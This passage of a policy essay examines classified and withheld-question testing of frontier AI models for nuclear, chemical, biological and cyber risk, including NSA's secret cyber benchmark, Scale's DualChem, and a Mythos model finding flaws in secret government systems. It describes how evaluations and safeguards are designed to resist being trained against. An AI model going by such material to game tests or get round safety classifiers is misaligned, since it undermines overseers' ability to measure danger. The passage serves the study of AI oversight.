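These figures show how often a model answers correctly. Scale presents DualChem as a way to study uplift, but the figures do not measure it, and nobody has reported how a novice with a search engine would do on the same 600 questions. Still, Scale could publish the figures within weeks of finishing, and a chemist without a clearance could dispute them. Scale withholds the questions so that developers cannot train their models on them. It did not need the government to classify anything, and it thinks it could repeat the exercise "across any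 domains." Scale has a commercial interest in that claim because it sells this kind of work, but its method does look easier to copy than NNSA's.

### Who was supposed to run the classified tests

President Biden's 2024 memorandum treated chemistry and biology more tentatively than the other fields, ordering a plan instead of a testing capability (White House, 2024). DOE, the Department of Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute (CAISI's predecessor) had 210 days, until May 22, 2025, to draft a roadmap for classified evaluations in consultation with the Pentagon. DOE then had until July 21 to set up a pilot project with the staff and facilities for classified tests.

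The drafters evidently had doubts, because they asked Homeland Security to assess whether proposed classified tests were feasible, as well as to supply threat information and help interpret the results. They told the planners to decide how many such tests the country needed and how urgently. They also wanted safeguards to prevent anyone from mistaking the tests for "offensive capability development," and the biological treaty raises the same concern about appearances.

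Dividing the work among three agencies made sense because none of them knows its field as well as NNSA knows its own. But it also meant that no one agency had to produce a result.

Neither the roadmap nor any finding from the pilot appears to be public. The agencies may have finished the roadmap and the pilot in secret, or the change of president in January 2025 may have stopped the work before the deadlines. President Trump rescinded the memorandum in June 2026, so the agencies no longer have a public instruction to continue.

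Four weeks after the memorandum, the Commerce Department set up the TRAINS Taskforce, through which agencies can cooperate on areas including chemical and biological security. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the Pentagon, Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health, and DOE with ten of its laboratories among the first members. The members planned joint red-teaming, but the announcement contains no results and does not make clear which tests they would classify. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

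The government has also paid for outside expertise in chemistry and biology, as one would expect in fields where it does not already have most of the expertise itself. GovernmentContracts.us' *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025) reproduces a notice of agreements with several suppliers, worth up to $3 million in total, to test AI models in Gaithersburg, Maryland, where NIST has its headquarters. The agreements could run for five years. Over that period, spending would average at most $600,000 a year, about the cost of two of the analysts Anthropic was hiring to watch for nuclear and radiological misuse.

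### Cyber security

Cyber security looks more promising at first because intelligence agencies have secrets in this field. They collect vulnerabilities (flaws that let an intruder into a system) and build exploits (programs that use those flaws). The NSA employs many people mainly for this work.

But secret software flaws go out of date quickly. A bomb design from the 1950s would still work today, whereas an exploit stops working on any machine whose owner has patched the flaw. Others can also find the same flaw. Suppose, with invented numbers, that NSA built a test around 100 secret flaws and that outsiders discovered or patched 5 percent of the remaining ones each month. After a year, only about 54 would still be secret. NNSA can reuse a question about weapon physics for decades, although it may not want to.

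Cyber security expertise is also widespread. Software companies, security firms and universities employ people to find and fix flaws, and Anthropic can do a lot of testing without the US government. It reported five cyber evaluations for Opus 5, and Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model against simulated networks. Opus 5 was better than its predecessor at finding flaws but far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

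An even bigger difference is that attackers in cyber security can check a model's answers themselves. They can run an exploit against a copy of the target software and know in seconds whether it works. Nobody can test a bomb design from a chatbot without plutonium, which is why an expert's confirmation is so valuable. Withholding the government's verdict therefore protects much less in cyber security than in nuclear weapons.

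The Associated Press reported in June 2026 that an AI model had been used to test government systems, the reverse of the nuclear pattern, in which the government tests the model. In the version NDTV published, an unnamed US official said Anthropic had worked with intelligence agencies to try its Mythos model on computer systems that the Associated Press called "highly sensitive and secret." Mythos identified vulnerabilities within hours. The test was part of Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic and other companies use the model to find weaknesses in critical software before attackers do.

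Senator Mark Warner had described the result more dramatically at a hearing on June 11, saying the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. He attributed the account to General Joshua Rudd, who heads NSA and US Cyber Command. The official cautioned that finding the flaws quickly did not mean Mythos could exploit them in that time. NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

The official's version is safer to rely on. Warner was repeating what someone else had told him, and people summarizing a briefing can easily turn "found a way in" into "broke in". But the official was anonymous, and the cautious wording leaves open whether Mythos could have used the flaws after another day's work. Neither account gives the number or severity of the weaknesses, and a minor flaw in an isolated network may be useless to an intruder who can't reach it.

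In NNSA's tests, experts compared Claude's replies with secret answers they already had. In the Mythos test, the target was secret, but the model found the flaws during the test. The system's owners would presumably have fixed any flaws they already knew about, so there was no answer key to protect. The most sensitive information was what the test produced, a list of flaws in secret government systems.

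It is much harder to give a company useful feedback from cyber tests than from nuclear ones. NNSA could write a list of worrying nuclear topics without giving away a design. A list of worrying cyber topics would either be so generic that any security firm could write it, or identify particular flaws and so guide attackers. If a flaw is in commercial software that the government happens to use, officials also have to decide whether to tell the manufacturer. Telling the manufacturer protects everyone who uses the product, but it ends any chance of using the flaw against an adversary. Nuclear testers never face that choice, because the physics of a weapon is not a flaw that a manufacturer can fix.

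The Mythos test was also meant to help defenders, so it is weak evidence of how much the model would help an attacker who could turn to other tools. More than 100 security experts and executives told the government in a letter that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and weaponizing flaws but "not uniquely good." They wanted the administration to lift its restrictions on the models, which gave them a reason to play down the danger. Many also said they regularly used other models for security work, which they would know firsthand.

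Some cyber safeguards depend on distinctions that people can draw without classified information. Anthropic lets every user of Opus 5 look for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write, but blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, the form that computers run. Defenders usually have the source code for their own software, which attackers often lack. The rule will sometimes be wrong, but an engineer without a security clearance can understand and improve it.

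### NSA's classified benchmark

Cyber security is the field where the Trump administration has gone furthest toward classified testing. On June 2, 2026, the president signed an executive order directing the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the civilian cyber agency, to maintain a "classified benchmarking process" for cyber capabilities. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release. A model that scores above a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model," and the government then asks for up to 30 days of access before the developer releases it to the first trusted partners. Developers take part voluntarily.

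This resembles the nuclear arrangement in that the test content is secret, the model is a commercial product, and the testing ends in a verdict. NSA's director decides when developers may see the assessments. The benchmark could help largely apart from protecting national secrets, because developers cannot train a model to pass a test they have never seen. Scale gets the same benefit with less secrecy by keeping DualChem's questions private.

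The administration finished the wider framework for reviewing models by early August but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The government does not have to publish the results, and neither it nor the companies have to say who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive." He did not give a result, but his statement is more than anyone has said about a particular Claude model and NNSA since 2024.

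The table compares the fields on the conditions that the nuclear arrangement relies on.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Biology | Chemistry | Cyber security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets that exist without the model | Yes, by statute | Some threat assessments | Some weapons knowledge | Yes, but they age quickly |
| Experts mostly in government | Yes | No | No | No |
| Model can enter an enclave | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
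| Findings can become shareable guidance | Yes, at least once | Probably, but untested in public | Probably, but untested in public | Hard, if they concern specific flaws |
| Company can build a safeguard from the guidance | Partly | Yes, and it can build much of it without | Yes, and it can build much of it without | Partly, since attack and defense look alike |

Radiological devices would sit closer to the chemistry column than to the nuclear one.

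### Who can correct a secret test

The best argument for classified testing is that governments know things companies don't. Senator Ted Budd wants more openness, but in a letter included in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he calls the NSA's expertise critical for assessing the vulnerabilities of leading models. No private tester knows as much as the NSA about how foreign intelligence services break into American networks, and a benchmark that ignored that knowledge would test for the wrong attacks.

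Secret tests can contain ordinary mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides whether a model meets it, with no outside experts to catch errors. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have cleared staff and secure buildings. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they have no stake in whether a developer's model passes. The agencies would still make the final decision.

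An extra review seems sensible, though it would use up part of a 30-day window. The nuclear field already has something similar in the weapons laboratories, which are federally funded centers with deep expertise. But they helped build Anthropic's classifier, so they would be reviewing partly their own work.

In biology, an independent reviewer with a clearance would be less help, because the people most likely to spot a mistake work in universities and companies. Anthropic has revised its tests in public, adding two ways of scoring Dyno's RNA task in the Opus 5 card after finding that they separated recent models better than its earlier measures. A classified test could keep using the worse measure for years without an outside statistician ever having the chance to object. Classified testing in biology and chemistry would therefore make sense as a small supplement to open testing, but it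 would be a poor replacement.

Recent events suggest that secrecy can displace open work. In June 2026, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration implemented the new order, according to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause came amid growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyber attacks or biological weapons. CAISI had previously published security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Budd says this helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

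The pause had not ended by November. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the center had no permanent director and an allocation of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Former officials said the White House had asked the staff to report to it informally. Critics feared this could soften the center's findings, while others thought it might bring the center more money and attention. There is no evidence yet that anyone has altered a finding, but such evidence would be hard to find because nothing has been published.

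The center can still publish methods, so the public can comment on how the government should measure danger, though not on how much it found. On November 24 the center asked for comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI.)

### Parts that transfer without the secrecy

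An agency can write a list of indicators without a legal category like Restricted Data. Homeland Security, for example, could give AI companies a list of biological topics that deserve a closer look, without the intelligence behind them. Academic experts could have suggested most of the entries, so the government's main contribution would be the few that came from threat information.

A company could easily spot those few if the government sent them by themselves. NNSA wrote the whole nuclear list, so no single entry reveals where the agency got its information. In biology, a company that already had 200 topics from university scientists and then received five from an intelligence agency would know which five worried the agency. The agency could avoid this by sending a long list that mixed its own entries with obvious ones, much as Anthropic could refuse 50 engineering topics to hide one.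 This would take a little time and cause some needless false alarms.

Synthetic validation, which tests a classifier on invented prompts, transfers even more easily to these fields because it protects users' privacy as well as secret information. A hospital virologist, who has no more right than NNSA to read users' conversations, could check a classifier without seeing them. The company could also hire several experts who disagree with one another, which is hard to arrange when every reviewer needs a clearance.

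The method's weakness would also carry over to other fields. Anthropic admitted that its invented nuclear conversations were clearer than real ones, and biology has far more borderline cases, since vaccine research and weapons research can involve the same organism and equipment. DualChem's deliberately ambiguous questions are a better model for a biology test than NNSA's clear examples. In cyber security, even a perfectly realistic prompt might not show whether a request is legitimate. Breaking into a company's network is a crime unless the company has agreed to it, and a hired tester and a criminal may ask for help in identical words. An AI company can handle that better by checking who its users are.

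Outside testers can also keep their questions private without a Top Secret network, as Dyno and Scale do. The remaining difficulty is that a developer may not want to give a small laboratory a copy of its most valuable model. In March 2026, CAISI began working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). If that work succeeds, a university laboratory could test a model without showing its questions to the developer or receiving the weights.
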